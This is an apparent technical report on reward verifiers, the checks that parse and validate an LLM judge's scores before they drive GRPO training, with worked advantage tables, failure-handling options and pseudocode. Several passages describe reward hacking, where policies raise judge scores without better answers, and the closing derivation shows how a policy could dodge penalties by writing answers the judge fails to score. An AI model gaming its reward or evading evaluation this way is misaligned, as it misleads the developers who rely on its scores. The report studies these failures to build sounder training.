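# Reward verifiers: checking a judge model's scores before they train a policy

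## How a judge's score reaches the policy, and what a reward verifier checks

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its responses and adjusting its weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. For arithmetic or code, a program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key or running tests. No such program exists for a clinical summary or an explanation of a physics paper, so developers often use a second language model, the judge, to score these responses.

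A judge produces text, but the training program needs a number. The text may break off before the score, the score may lie outside the scale, a stated total may not match its parts, or two judgments of the same response may contradict each other. A reward verifier checks for such faults before the score is used in training and determines what happens to a score that fails. "Reward verifier" is a descriptive name. Descriptions of published systems call the same work parsing safeguards, failure handling or masking, and several cover it in a few lines of an appendix.

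### One training step

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) describe a complete step of this kind in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, to answer questions drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A larger model had written a rubric for each question in advance, listing 5 to 10 weighted criteria.

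Each training step starts with 64 questions, and the policy writes a group of 32 responses to each. The judge, a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-20B, reads each response together with the rubric and the source passage, which the policy never sees. These 2,048 judge calls take up most of the step's running time. For each response, the judge returns a JSON object (text organized into named fields) with a score for every criterion, a total, the maximum possible total and a short justification. The training program parses this text and divides the awarded points by the rubric's total weight to get a reward between 0 and 1.

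From here on, the optimiser uses only that single number for each response, not the criterion scores or the justification, so any errors in the judge's output have to be caught before this point.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns the rewards into advantages. An advantage is a signed number that sets how strongly the update makes a response more or less likely. For response i in a group of G responses:

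Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization train an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, and compare each response with that prediction. GRPO drops this network and compares each response with the group's average instead. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the resulting number, called the advantage, applies equally to every token of the response. A positive advantage raises the probability of all those tokens and a negative one lowers it. Two limits restrict the size of the change, whether or not its direction is right: a clip that removes any benefit from moving a token's probability past a threshold in one update (20 percent either way in the run by Bhattarai and colleagues), and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

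### Why one bad reward reaches the whole group

The mean and standard deviation both depend on every reward in the group, so a single wrong reward changes the advantages of responses that the judge scored correctly. Suppose four responses deserve 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, but the judge mistakenly uses a ten-point scale for the best one and gives it an 8.

| Response | Intended reward | Advantage | Recorded reward | Advantage |
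|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.41 | 8 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.56 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.56 |
| D | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.4 | −0.62 |

Response A is hardly affected, and the damage falls on the other three. B and C were average and should have had no effect on the update, but the policy now learns to avoid them almost as much as D, which was clearly worse. The inflated standard deviation has nearly erased the difference between B and D.

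A small scoring error can change the advantages as much as a large one, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three responses score 0.60 and the fourth scores 0.61, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 8. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages are larger for questions the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right, because the standard deviation is low there. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that judge noise is amplified in the same way when the responses to a prompt have nearly identical rewards. When all rewards in a group are equal, the group gives no gradient. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and *OR Else* (2026) includes this constant in its formula.

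The sign of an advantage also depends on the group average. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that a response known to have failed still receives a positive advantage whenever its reward is above a low group average. An invalid reward that lowers the average makes this more likely.

Variants of the formula keep this dependence. Bhattarai and colleagues compare each response's reward with the mean of the other 31 instead of all 32, which only multiplies the numerator by 32/31. One bad reward still affects the baselines of the other 31 responses and the standard deviation used for all 32.

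### Judge, answer verifier and reward verifier

In reinforcement learning, "verifier" usually means an answer verifier, which examines the policy's response and returns a verdict on it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these verifiers and sorts the verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and test whether it is equivalent to a reference. Execution-based checkers run a program against tests or check a proof. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. A reward verifier examines the judge's output and does not evaluate the response. A language model that compares answers with a key is both a judge and an answer verifier, and its own output may still fail to parse.

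Software documentation adds to the confusion over terms. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge Verification*, a tutorial for its NeMo Gym training software, uses "verification" for the whole process of turning a response into a reward. One function takes the policy's answer, calls the judge, searches the judge's text for a verdict label and returns a number. Only the few lines that handle a missing label or a failed call act as a reward verifier.

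*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) used a reward that added an answer verifier's result to a judge's score. For some outputs, the answer verifier found the code completely broken and returned 0. If the judge gives such an output partial credit of 0.4, at a weight of 0.5, the total is 0.2, and GRPO reinforces the output whenever 0.2 exceeds the group's average. A reward verifier would accept the 0.4 because it is a valid number. The paper instead proposes setting the judge's term to 0 whenever the answer verifier returns 0.

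### Whose output is malformed

The policy and the judge can both produce output that can't be parsed. When the policy does, a penalty may be appropriate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a policy to analyse an agent's work and deliver a verdict, and gives a reward of 0 to an analysis with no parseable verdict. This is fair because the policy can learn to state its verdict. But when the judge's output is cut off or its server times out, the failure ordinarily carries no information about the policy's response. Recording a 0 then marks the response as bad even though it was never assessed.

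*iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a coding model, says that its developers had to stop the policy from learning from infrastructure failures as if they were its own. The rewards there came from running code rather than from a judge model, but a garbled judgment poses the same problem as a crashed test machine. NVIDIA's tutorial gives the two kinds of failure different rewards. An empty answer from the policy gets 0.0, while a judge call that fails or yields no verdict gets 0.5, halfway between the rewards for a bad and a good response.

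OpenAI's fine-tuning service distinguishes sample errors from judge errors in its records but not in the reward. OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference page for the interface, lists one error flag for a sample that cannot be parsed and others for a grader model that returns unreadable output, refuses or hits a server error. But according to OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to the feature, which the company is now phasing out, every non-numeric judge output receives a score of 0. Developers can use the flags to tell what happened, but the score passed to the optimiser does not include that information.

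Merging the two kinds of failure also makes the diagnostics ambiguous. Bhattarai and colleagues assign zero when parsing fails, and they report that zero-reward outcomes fell steadily during training. The policy may have written fewer worthless answers, or later answers may have been easier for the judge to grade in the required format.

The two are not always easy to tell apart. A very long response can use up the judge's token budget, and a response that contains its own verdict labels can mislead the parser if the judge quotes it. Failures that cluster on one kind of response are informative, and how the reward verifier handles them will affect what the policy learns about that kind of response.

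### Four levels of check

The simplest check is whether the judge's output parses and contains every required field. For a rubric, *RecurSE* (2026) accepts the output only if it has a valid numbered decision for every criterion, so nine verdicts on ten criteria fail. NVIDIA's example parser uses a looser rule. It takes the first verdict label in the judge's text, so if the judge mentions one label while reasoning and then settles on the other, the parser returns the wrong verdict without an error.

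The verifier next checks that each score lies on the scale set by the prompt. Many systems clip an out-of-range score to the nearest permitted value instead of rejecting it, which can hide the fault. If the maximum is 1 and a judge slips into a ten-point scale, a 3 for a poor response would be clipped to 1, which is full marks. It also matters whether the check applies to each criterion's score or only to the total. Bhattarai and colleagues define each criterion's score as lying between 0 and the criterion's weight, but the clipping they describe applies to the final reward. A judge could award 6 points on a criterion worth 3, and the total would still pass if the other scores were low.

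A program can check a judge's arithmetic whenever the judge reports the same quantity twice. The JSON object in that system holds the criterion scores, their total and the maximum, so a program could confirm that the scores add up to the total and that the maximum equals the rubric's weight. This check would take little compute, but Bhattarai and colleagues don't include it in their list of safeguards, which are low-temperature judging, structured parsing, clipping, and a score of zero on parse failure. A mismatch shows that at least one figure is wrong, though the criterion scores may be sound even when their total is wrong.

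Checking whether judgments agree is the most demanding level, because it requires more than one output. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) have two judges rate each response and divide the gap between the ratings by the length of the scale. They count a result above 0.30 as strong disagreement, which on a five-point scale means a gap of more than 1.2 points. If a judge compares responses in pairs, the training program can instead swap the order of the two responses and check whether the judge still prefers the same one. It can also look for a preference cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits all three verdicts.

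Agreement checks require more judge calls, and at 2,048 calls per step a second judge is a serious expense. A contradiction shows that some judgment is wrong but not which one, and agreement is weak evidence of truth when judges share their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges together provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

When a check fails, the reward verifier has five main options:

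- Retry: call the judge again, or ask it to correct the output that the parser could not read, for which *RPRA* (2026) has a dedicated prompt.
- Zero-fill: record a reward of 0 and train on it.
- Mask: leave the response out of the group's mean and standard deviation and out of the loss.
- Drop the group: discard every response to that prompt.
- Repair: rebuild a usable score from what the judge did return, for instance by recomputing a total.

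Systems combine these methods. *iCoder-27B* first retries the scoring. If a response still has no score, it assigns that response a number outside the range from 0 to 1, which cannot be mistaken for a real reward. The code that computes the group's statistics uses this number to find the responses to mask.

### A valid reward can still be wrong

The checks above test whether a judge's output follows stated rules, not whether its judgment is right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which retries, repairs and excludes faulty rubrics in much the same way, states that its structural checks do not verify factual correctness. A judge can assess an answer correctly but return broken JSON, or return valid JSON that credits the answer for things it does not contain. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls the second fault Vacuous Credit, where the judge gives a high score on a criterion although the response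 lacks the information or action that the criterion requires.

Such an error is a false positive, which rewards a bad response, while a false negative withholds reward from a good one. Neither is rare in well-formed verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

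*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes training with a reward that cannot be malformed. The training program converts how strongly the judge favours the word "Yes" over "No" into a number between 0 and 1, rather than parsing a written score, so a missing field or an out-of-range value cannot occur. Policies trained with GRPO on 5,473 grade-school mathematics problems still showed reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at the task. The judge accepted more and more of their answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. A filter for invalid rewards would not have helped, because there were none to remove.

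Detecting reward hacking requires a measurement that does not come from the judge. OpenAI's guide advises comparing a model's grader scores with evaluations by human experts. Bhattarai and colleagues saw held-out rubric reward rise from 26.1 to 71.7 percent, but the same judge had supplied the training reward, and they acknowledge that this figure alone cannot rule out hacking. Their better evidence is a gain from 25.2 to 33.9 percent on GPQA Main, a multiple-choice science test that needs no judge. That gain comes from one training run without repeated seeds, and it reflects the whole recipe, so it cannot show how much the parsing, clipping and zero-filling contributed.

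## Invalid judge outputs and the checks that published systems describe

Developers describe their reward verifiers mostly in appendices, prompt templates and software manuals. These texts show which faults the developers expected and how their programs handle them, but seldom how often a check found a fault. A system may also run undocumented checks.

### A catalogue of invalid rewards

The examples in this table are invented and share one rubric. The policy has summarized a drug trial, and the judge can award up to 10 points: 4 for stating the main result, 3 for giving the number of patients, 2 for naming a limitation and 1 for using plain language.

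| Fault | Invented example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated JSON | The reply stops at `"limitation":` with no value and no closing bracket | The JSON parser reports an error |
| Missing criterion | The object is complete but has no score for the limitation | Comparing the field names with the rubric |
| Score above its weight | Plain language gets 5 points out of 1 | Comparing each score with its weight |
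| Total unequal to the sum | The scores are 4, 3, 1 and 1, and the stated total is 8 | Addition |
| Score against the reasoning | "The summary never gives the number of patients", with 3 out of 3 for that criterion | Reading the text |
| Timeout or empty reply | The server sends nothing within 300 seconds | The program that made the call |

A simple program can find all of these except a score that contradicts the reasoning, which takes a person or another model to detect. The order of the fields affects how likely that contradiction is. A language model generates text from left to right, so reasoning written after the score cannot have influenced it. The JSON template of Bhattarai and colleagues puts the reasoning last, after the scores and totals, although a judge that thinks before answering may already have worked through the criteria. NVIDIA's example prompt asks for the analysis first,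 then the verdict on a new line.

Some faults get past a carelessly written check. Python's standard JSON reader accepts the value NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A program that rejects scores below 0 or above the weight therefore lets NaN through, while one that accepts only scores between 0 and the weight rejects it. When two entries have the same name, the reader keeps only the last, so if a judge scores one criterion twice, the first score is discarded without an error.

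A range check also misses a judge that uses too small a scale. If the main result is worth 4 points and the judge writes 0.75 to mean three quarters of the credit, the program records 0.75 points instead of 3. The two conventions are easy to confuse. Bhattarai and colleagues define criterion scores as points in their main text, but a formula in their appendix treats them as fractions to be multiplied by the weight.

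The table leaves out contradictions between separate judgments, such as preference cycles.

### Rejecting the whole output or filling one gap

Bhattarai and colleagues accept or reject each judgment as a whole. If the judge's output is malformed, they assign a zero, which they call conservative and prefer to an optimistic repair.

They check numbers much less strictly. Suppose the judge gives full points for the result and the number of patients, 7 of the 10 available, but its output breaks off before the closing bracket. The response gets a reward of 0. Now suppose the judge finishes its output and gives full points on the first three criteria, but awards 5 points out of 1 for plain language. The points add up to 14, so the reward is 1.4 before clipping, and the program records the maximum of 1.

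The same team used a different rule for the rubrics, which a model wrote before training began. Their program discarded any question that had too few criteria, too little total weight, an empty text, a missing field or a negative weight. Discarding a rubric does little harm at that stage because no response depends on it. But discarding a judgment during training leaves a gap in the scores for a group of 32 responses that the policy has already generated.

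A fault can arise before any output check runs, because the program cuts the source passage to at most 50,000 characters before giving it to the judge. If the evidence for a criterion comes after the cut, the judge may return a well-formed score for that criterion without being able to check it.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles failures one criterion at a time. It studies rubrics in which some criteria depend on others, using medical conversations (HealthBench), writing tasks (WritingBench) and legal cases (PLawBench). The judge, Qwen3-8B, scores at most four criteria per call, with a limit of 1,024 output tokens and 300 seconds. A HealthBench rubric has 11.48 criteria on average, so a typical response takes three calls. If one call fails, the response loses at most four scores and keeps the rest.

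After each call, their program converts common variants of yes and no to true and false, clips scores to the permitted range and, where necessary, rescales them to between 0 and 1. In strict mode, an invalid output stops the run so that the developers can debug it. Outside strict mode, the scoring programs for WritingBench and PLawBench give each missing judgment a zero.

Strict mode suits the first few steps, when a failure often means that the parser doesn't match the output format specified in the prompt. It would be hard to use for a whole run. At three calls per response, 350 steps of 896 responses would make about 940,000 calls, and one failure in 100,000 would stop the run about nine times.

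NVIDIA recommends the opposite approach, in which judge failures never crash the server and the run continues with the fallback reward of 0.5. A broken judge can then go unnoticed. If the prompt specifies one pair of verdict labels and the parser looks for another, every parsed reply yields 0.5, so the rewards within each group are equal and the policy learns nothing. NVIDIA's troubleshooting table lists a constant reward of 0.0 as the symptom of mismatched labels, but its example code would produce a constant 0.5. Running five example prompts and inspecting the rewards before scaling up, as the tutorial advises, would expose either pattern.

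### When a zero is not conservative

Lv and colleagues explain that the zero fallback keeps parsing failures from turning into unsupported positive reward. That holds for criteria that add points. Their rubrics can also contain criteria with negative weights, where a high score means that the response did something wrong. The basic reward formula that they start from is:

reward = (sum of weight × score over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

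The drug-trial rubric could also include a penalty of 4 points for recommending a dose that the trial never tested. A summary that earns all 10 points but recommends such a dose should get (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6. If the call that judges the penalty fails and the program fills in a zero, the summary gets 10 / 10 = 1, so the failure raises the reward by 0.4. For criteria with negative weights, a cautious fallback would be to count a missing judgment as a violation, though this would punish responses that did nothing wrong.

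An invalid output for one criterion can also affect the scores of criteria that depend on it. GEAR, a method proposed by Lv and colleagues, reduces a criterion's score when the response fails another criterion on which it depends. If the prerequisite is strong, the dependent criterion keeps only 20 percent of its score. In one example from their prompts, a patient has a potassium level of 3.9. One criterion requires the response to explain that this level is normal, and a second, which depends on the first, requires it to conclude that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause.

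Suppose these criteria are worth 5 and 3 points and a response meets both, so its reward should be 8 / 8 = 1. If the judgment on the first criterion is missing and counts as zero, the basic formula gives 3 / 8 = 0.375. GEAR also cuts the second criterion's points to a fifth, because its prerequisite now appears to have failed, and the reward falls to 0.6 / 8 = 0.075.

The method can lose penalties in the same way. In another example, the penalty for recommending a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy depends on a criterion about mentioning that the patient is pregnant. If that criterion is not met, the penalty drops to zero. Filling in a zero for the pregnancy judgment would therefore cancel the penalty even if the judge had found the dangerous recommendation. Both examples come from HealthBench, for which Lv and colleagues do not describe a fallback, so they illustrate the formula and not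 a recorded failure.

GEAR raised the average benchmark score of a Qwen2.5-7B policy from 66.4 to 72.6 over three runs per method. This comparison does not test the fallback, because every method received the same judge outputs and differed only in how it combined them.

### One rubric with a missing criterion

A program can keep a partly valid judgment by counting the missing criterion as zero or by removing its weight from the denominator. In the drug-trial rubric, for example, the judge might omit the score for naming a limitation, which is worth 2 points.

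| Summary | Result (4) | Patients (3) | Limitation (2) | Language (1) | Missing counts as zero | Missing leaves the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 3 | missing | 1 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Weak | 1 | 0 | missing | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Counting a missing score as zero assumes that the response failed the criterion completely, while removing the criterion's weight assumes that the response would have earned the same share of the missing points as it earned of the others. If S is the number of points awarded, W the full weight and w the missing weight, the second assumption adds w × S/(W − w) points. Adding these to S and dividing by W gives S/(W − w), which is the score after the weight is removed.

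The two results differ by the second reward multiplied by w/W, so the choice matters most for good responses. The difference is 0.20 for the strong summary and 0.05 for the weak one. The choice can also reverse a ranking. A third summary with complete scores of 4, 3, 1 and 1 gets 0.90, which is higher than the strong summary's reward if the strong summary's missing criterion counts as zero, and lower if that criterion is left out of the denominator. The parsing rule would then change which responses GRPO reinforces.

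Removing a criterion makes most sense when the criterion does not apply. If a rubric asks how the summary reports side effects and the trial did not measure any, the judge should be able to write "not applicable", and the program can then leave out that criterion's points for every response to the prompt. A missing field does not show that the criterion is inapplicable. If the program treats it as "not applicable", the score rises whenever the judge skips a criterion that the response would have failed.

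Whether a criterion applies can also depend on the response. Removing the criterion only where it doesn't apply gives responses in the same group different maximums, so GRPO compares scores that were calculated on different criteria. Lv and colleagues avoid this by keeping the sum of all positive weights as the denominator. A bonus whose condition is absent adds no points, but its weight still counts towards the maximum. A response can therefore score lower because of a bonus that was never relevant to it.

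A long rubric doesn't reliably average these gaps away either. Bhattarai and colleagues show that independent errors that average zero shrink when a judge scores several criteria. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the variance of the error falls by a factor of 10²/(4² + 3² + 2² + 1²), or about 3.3. Filling gaps with zero breaks the assumption that errors average zero, because on a criterion with positive weight the error always lowers the reward. Truncation also tends to remove the criteria at the end of the list, so the same ones go missing each time.

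### Totals that a program could check

In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) ask their judge model for enough numbers to check most of its arithmetic. They trained policies on mathematics, instruction following and general chat, and used the judge only for the chat prompts. They made the judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on evaluations by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

For a prompt with explicit requirements, the judge first writes a rubric of 3 to 8 criteria whose weights should sum to 1. The program stores the rubric and uses it for all four responses to the prompt. For each response, the judge then gives every criterion an assessment, evidence, a score from 0 to 1 and a weighted contribution, and returns a final reward. A program could check that the weights sum to 1, that each contribution equals the score times the weight, and that the contributions add up to the final reward.

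With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5, the contributions are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.80. A final reward of 0.90 must be wrong, but 0.30 might be right, because the prompt allows a severe safety or instruction-following failure to cap the score. The output has no field for recording a cap, so a program cannot distinguish a deliberate reduction from an arithmetic mistake. Adding a field for the cap and the reason for it would solve this.

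Zhang and colleagues use the final reward as the training signal and do not describe comparing it with the contributions. They tested the judge as a whole by replacing it with direct scoring by Qwen3-8B, which lowered the average chat score of the Qwen3-4B policy from 46.9 to 43.5. This drop reflects the combined effect of the judge's fine-tuning and the prompt-specific criteria. The test did not involve arithmetic checks.

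For open-ended prompts such as creative writing, the same judge writes 4 to 7 comments without numbers and then gives one final reward. The judge is instructed that this reward is not a simple average. A program can check that the reward lies between 0 and 1 and that every aspect has a comment, but it can't check the reward against a sum because the comments have no scores.

The simplest protection against a wrong total from the judge is to ignore it and have the program add the criterion scores, as in the reward formula of Bhattarai and colleagues. Their algorithm listing is less specific and divides the judge's output by the rubric's weight. With a rubric weight of 10 and scores of 4, 3, 1 and 1, a program that read a stated total of 8 would produce a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.9.

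### Strict and lenient parsers

Whether an output counts as valid can depend on which program checks it. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) give one of the most explicit definitions of a valid output in *AdaGuard*. They train a guard model that reads a list of rules and a record of what an AI agent did, then writes an analysis and lists the rules the agent broke. An output is parse-valid if it has a non-empty analysis and complete opening and closing tags, and if its rule identifiers all belong to the current list and appear only once. It may not combine a rule identifier with the marker for "no rule violated". An output that reaches the 640-token limit unfinished is invalid.

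Invalid outputs get −1, and the program does not sort, deduplicate or repair anything. If the correct answer is rules 2 and 4 from a list of five, short outputs receive these rewards:

| Guard's answer | Status | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | Correct | 1 |
| 4, 2 | Valid, wrong order | 0.875 |
| 2 | Valid, incomplete | 0.33 |
| 2, 2, 4 | Invalid, repeated rule | −1 |
| 2, 9 | Invalid, unknown rule | −1 |

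Deleting the repeated 2 would raise that answer's reward from −1 to 1. This strictness is reasonable because the guard is the policy being trained. The definition of a valid list would also work well for a frozen judge that reports which rules a response broke, if a retry replaced the penalty.

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) are more lenient about labels in *SEVA*. Their model decides whether a source document supports a claim, and their program treats "yes", "true", "entailment" and "supported" as the same answer, and "no", "false", "contradiction" and "neutral" as the opposite. This keeps outputs usable when their meaning is clear, but each list of synonyms suits one task. "Neutral" here means that the document neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the claim counts as unsupported. In a judge's verdict on two responses, the same word would more naturally mean a tie.

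Parsing can also fail intermittently when a judge writes out its reasoning. NVIDIA attributes these failures to reasoning text that ends up in the part of the output the parser reads, and advises removing that text before parsing. Removing it is especially important if the parser accepts the first label it finds, as NVIDIA's own example does.

### How often outputs fail

None of the judge-based systems above reports what share of its judgments failed to parse. SEVA gives the clearest measured rates, although they are for a policy, not a judge scoring another model. Its outputs were valid JSON 72 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 100 percent of the time after reinforcement learning. The reward gave 0 to unparseable outputs and included partial credit for complete fields. In a comparison run that rewarded only the correct label, about 72 percent of outputs were still valid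 after 350 steps, even though unparseable outputs also earned 0. A frozen judge is not trained, so its failure rate has no comparable reason to improve.

GPT-4o-mini, whose job was closer to a judge's, produced the fine-tuning examples. Yuan and colleagues checked each annotation for valid JSON with all required fields, a permitted status for each piece of evidence, a permitted verdict for each reasoning step, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They allowed up to three attempts before discarding an example. About 92 percent passed, but they do not say whether this figure includes retries.

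SEVA also shows that passing these format checks says little about accuracy. Its score for matching claims with evidence rose from 0.917 to 0.997 during reinforcement learning. The score's formula rewards non-empty quotations, permitted status words and reasonable lengths, but does not check whether the quotation appears in the source. The trained model's labels were correct 69.6 percent of the time on the main test.

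Even a low failure rate can affect many groups of responses. If 1 percent of judge calls failed independently, a step with 2,048 calls would contain about 20 invalid rewards. With 32 responses per group, about 27 percent of groups (1 − 0.99³²) would have at least one. At an 8 percent failure rate, about 93 percent of groups would have at least one.

In the run by Bhattarai and colleagues, worthless answers and parse failures both received zero rewards, so the falling number of zeros does not reveal the judge's failure rate. Suppose zeros fell from 12 to 4 percent of rewards. Worthless answers might have dropped from 11 to 3 percent while parse failures stayed at 1 percent, or parse failures might have dropped from 10 to 2 percent while worthless answers stayed at 2 percent. In the second case, average reward would rise even if the policy's answers did not improve.

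Parse failures probably do not explain most of the improvement in that run, however. For parsing alone to raise held-out reward from 26.1 to 71.7 percent, about 64 percent of the judgments of the untrained model's answers would have had to fail to parse. The paper does not report separate counts of the two kinds of zero or a second run with different failure handling. Both would be needed to determine how much smaller the real gain was and whether the zeros changed what the policy learned.

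### A reward verifier in pseudocode

The invented verifier below runs the checks in order, from those that need only the judge's reply to those that need the rubric and arithmetic. It returns a reason with every result, so failed parses and bad answers stay separate in the records.

The checker marks a judge's reply invalid, and returns the reason, if the call timed out or the reply is empty. Otherwise, it removes any reasoning before the JSON and checks that the remaining text is one complete JSON object with all required fields. The scored criteria must match the rubric, with none repeated, and each score must be a number from 0 to that criterion's weight. The reply's `max_total` must equal the sum of the weights. A reply that fails any of these checks is also invalid. For the rest, the checker returns the sum of the scores divided by the sum of the weights. If the reply's `total` differs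 from the sum of its scores, the checker still accepts the reply but notes that it recomputed the total.

function get_reward(response, rubric):
    reason = none
    repeat up to 3 times:
        reply = call the judge, adding reason to the prompt if there is one
        reward, reason = check(reply, rubric)
        if reward is not INVALID:
            return reward, reason
    return INVALID, reason
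```

The retry prompt describes the error in the judge's previous output because an identical call at a temperature near zero will often reproduce it. After three failures, the function returns INVALID instead of a number, and the training program either zero-fills or masks the response, much as the iCoder-27B code does with its out-of-range value.

Now let the judge return this assessment of a drug-trial summary:

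```
{"scores": {"result": 4, "patients": 3, "limitation": 1, "language": 5},
 "total": 13, "max_total": 10,
 "reasoning": "Clear, with the result and the number of patients."}
```

The reply parses, all fields are present, the four criteria match the rubric, and the total is correct (4 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 13). It fails the check because the language score is 5 on a criterion worth 1 point. Clipping only the final reward would have produced the maximum of 1. Clipping each score would have reduced the 5 to 1 and produced a reward of 0.9, which is right if the 5 stood for full marks but wrong if it stood for 5 out of 10.

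The verifier calls the judge again with the reason "score out of range" and gets this reply:

```
{"scores": {"result": 4, "patients": 3, "limitation": 1, "language": 1},
 "total": 8, "max_total": 10,
 "reasoning": "Clear and complete, but it names no limitation."}
```

Every score is now in range. The scores add up to 9 and the stated total is 8, so the verifier recomputes the total and returns 0.9 with the reason "total recomputed". But the judge's reasoning indicates that the error is in the limitation score. If the summary names no limitation, that score should be 0, and the verifier has replaced a correct total of 8 with a wrong one. A stricter version would treat any mismatch as invalid and call the judge a third time. This would take one more call for every judgment in which only the addition was wrong.

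## What zeroing, masking and retrying do to the policy update

If the judge fails on every attempt, the training program has a response without a score and must still compute advantages for that response's group. Suppose four responses to one prompt should receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the judge fails on the best one. The table compares the correct advantages with those that GRPO computes under four ways of handling the failure. The calculations use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rewards.

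| Response | True reward | Correct | Zero-filled | Masked | Filled with 0.5 | Filled with the others' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (judge fails) | 0.8 | +1.34 | −1.34 | left out | +0.51 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.45 | +1.34 | +1.22 | +1.18 | +1.41 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.34 | −0.45 | −1.22 | −1.52 | −1.41 |

With zero-filling, the policy learns to avoid its best response, A, as strongly as it should have learned to repeat it. The update also reinforces C, which was below average. Masking ranks the other three responses correctly but gives the policy no signal about A. Removing A also lowers the group's average from 0.5 to 0.4, so B gets almost three times the advantage it should and C is no longer penalized.

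B's contribution to the update also depends on how the program averages the loss. If it averages over the valid responses only, as *iCoder-27B* does, B contributes 1.22/3 = 0.41. The correct value is 0.11, and zero-filling gives 1.34/4 = 0.34, so masking then overrates B slightly more than zero-filling does.

Filling the gap with the mean of the other scores gives A an advantage of 0, but it makes the other advantages about 15 percent larger than under masking, because the filled value lowers the standard deviation. If half the group's scores were missing, the increase would be 41 percent.

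If the judge fails on D instead, zero-filling does little harm because the recorded 0 is close to the deserved 0.2. The advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Masking is worse, because D gets no penalty and C gets −1.22 instead.

When each of the four responses is equally likely to be the one that fails, the average advantages are +0.66, +0.32, −0.20 and −0.78 under zero-filling, and +0.91, +0.37, −0.37 and −0.91 under masking. Both rules keep the responses in the correct order on average. A more serious problem arises when the judge fails more often on some kinds of response than on others.

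### What each rule optimises

The derivation below is this report's own. It covers one prompt and one update on newly sampled responses, and it ignores clipping, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the division by the standard deviation. It also assumes the judge stays the same during training and that whether it fails on one response does not depend on the others.

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and v(y) the probability that the judge returns a valid score for it. Let r(y) be the average of those valid scores. The derivation starts from the policy-gradient identity that Shen and colleagues set out:

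∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

Here ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more likely, and E is the average over responses that the policy samples. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and so ∇log π(y) averages to zero.

With zero-filling, a response gets its score with probability v(y) and 0 otherwise, so its average recorded reward is v(y)r(y). The average update then follows

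∇E[v(y) r(y)]

With masking, a response enters the update only if its score is valid, and its reward is then compared with the baseline b, the average of the valid rewards. The average update follows

∇E[v(y)(r(y) − b)], with b held fixed

The baseline no longer cancels, because v(y) multiplies it and differs between responses.

Suppose a policy can write a detailed answer worth 0.9, which the judge scores only 70 percent of the time, or a brief one worth 0.7, which it always scores. Zero-filling gives the detailed answer an average reward of 0.63 and the brief one 0.70, so the policy learns to write the worse answer because it is easier to judge. With masking, if the policy writes both equally often, the baseline b is about 0.78. The detailed answer's average advantage is then 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.78) = +0.08 and the brief one's is −0.08, so the update favours the better answer.

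Masking instead lets poor responses escape their penalty when they make the judge fail. In a group whose valid rewards average 0.5, an answer worth 0.2 contributes −0.3 if the judge always scores it. If an equally bad answer is so long that the judge runs out of tokens nine times in ten, it contributes only −0.03 on average. If the judge never scores it, it contributes 0, the same as an average answer. Above-average responses gain nothing from making the judge fail.

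This is selection bias, because the responses that reach the optimiser are not a fair sample of what the policy wrote. If the program averages the loss over N valid responses, the average update is (N − 1)/N times the gradient of the mean reward among responses that the judge can score. That objective does not include how often the judge can score a response, so a policy could raise it by writing excellent answers where it can and ones the judge can't score everywhere else.

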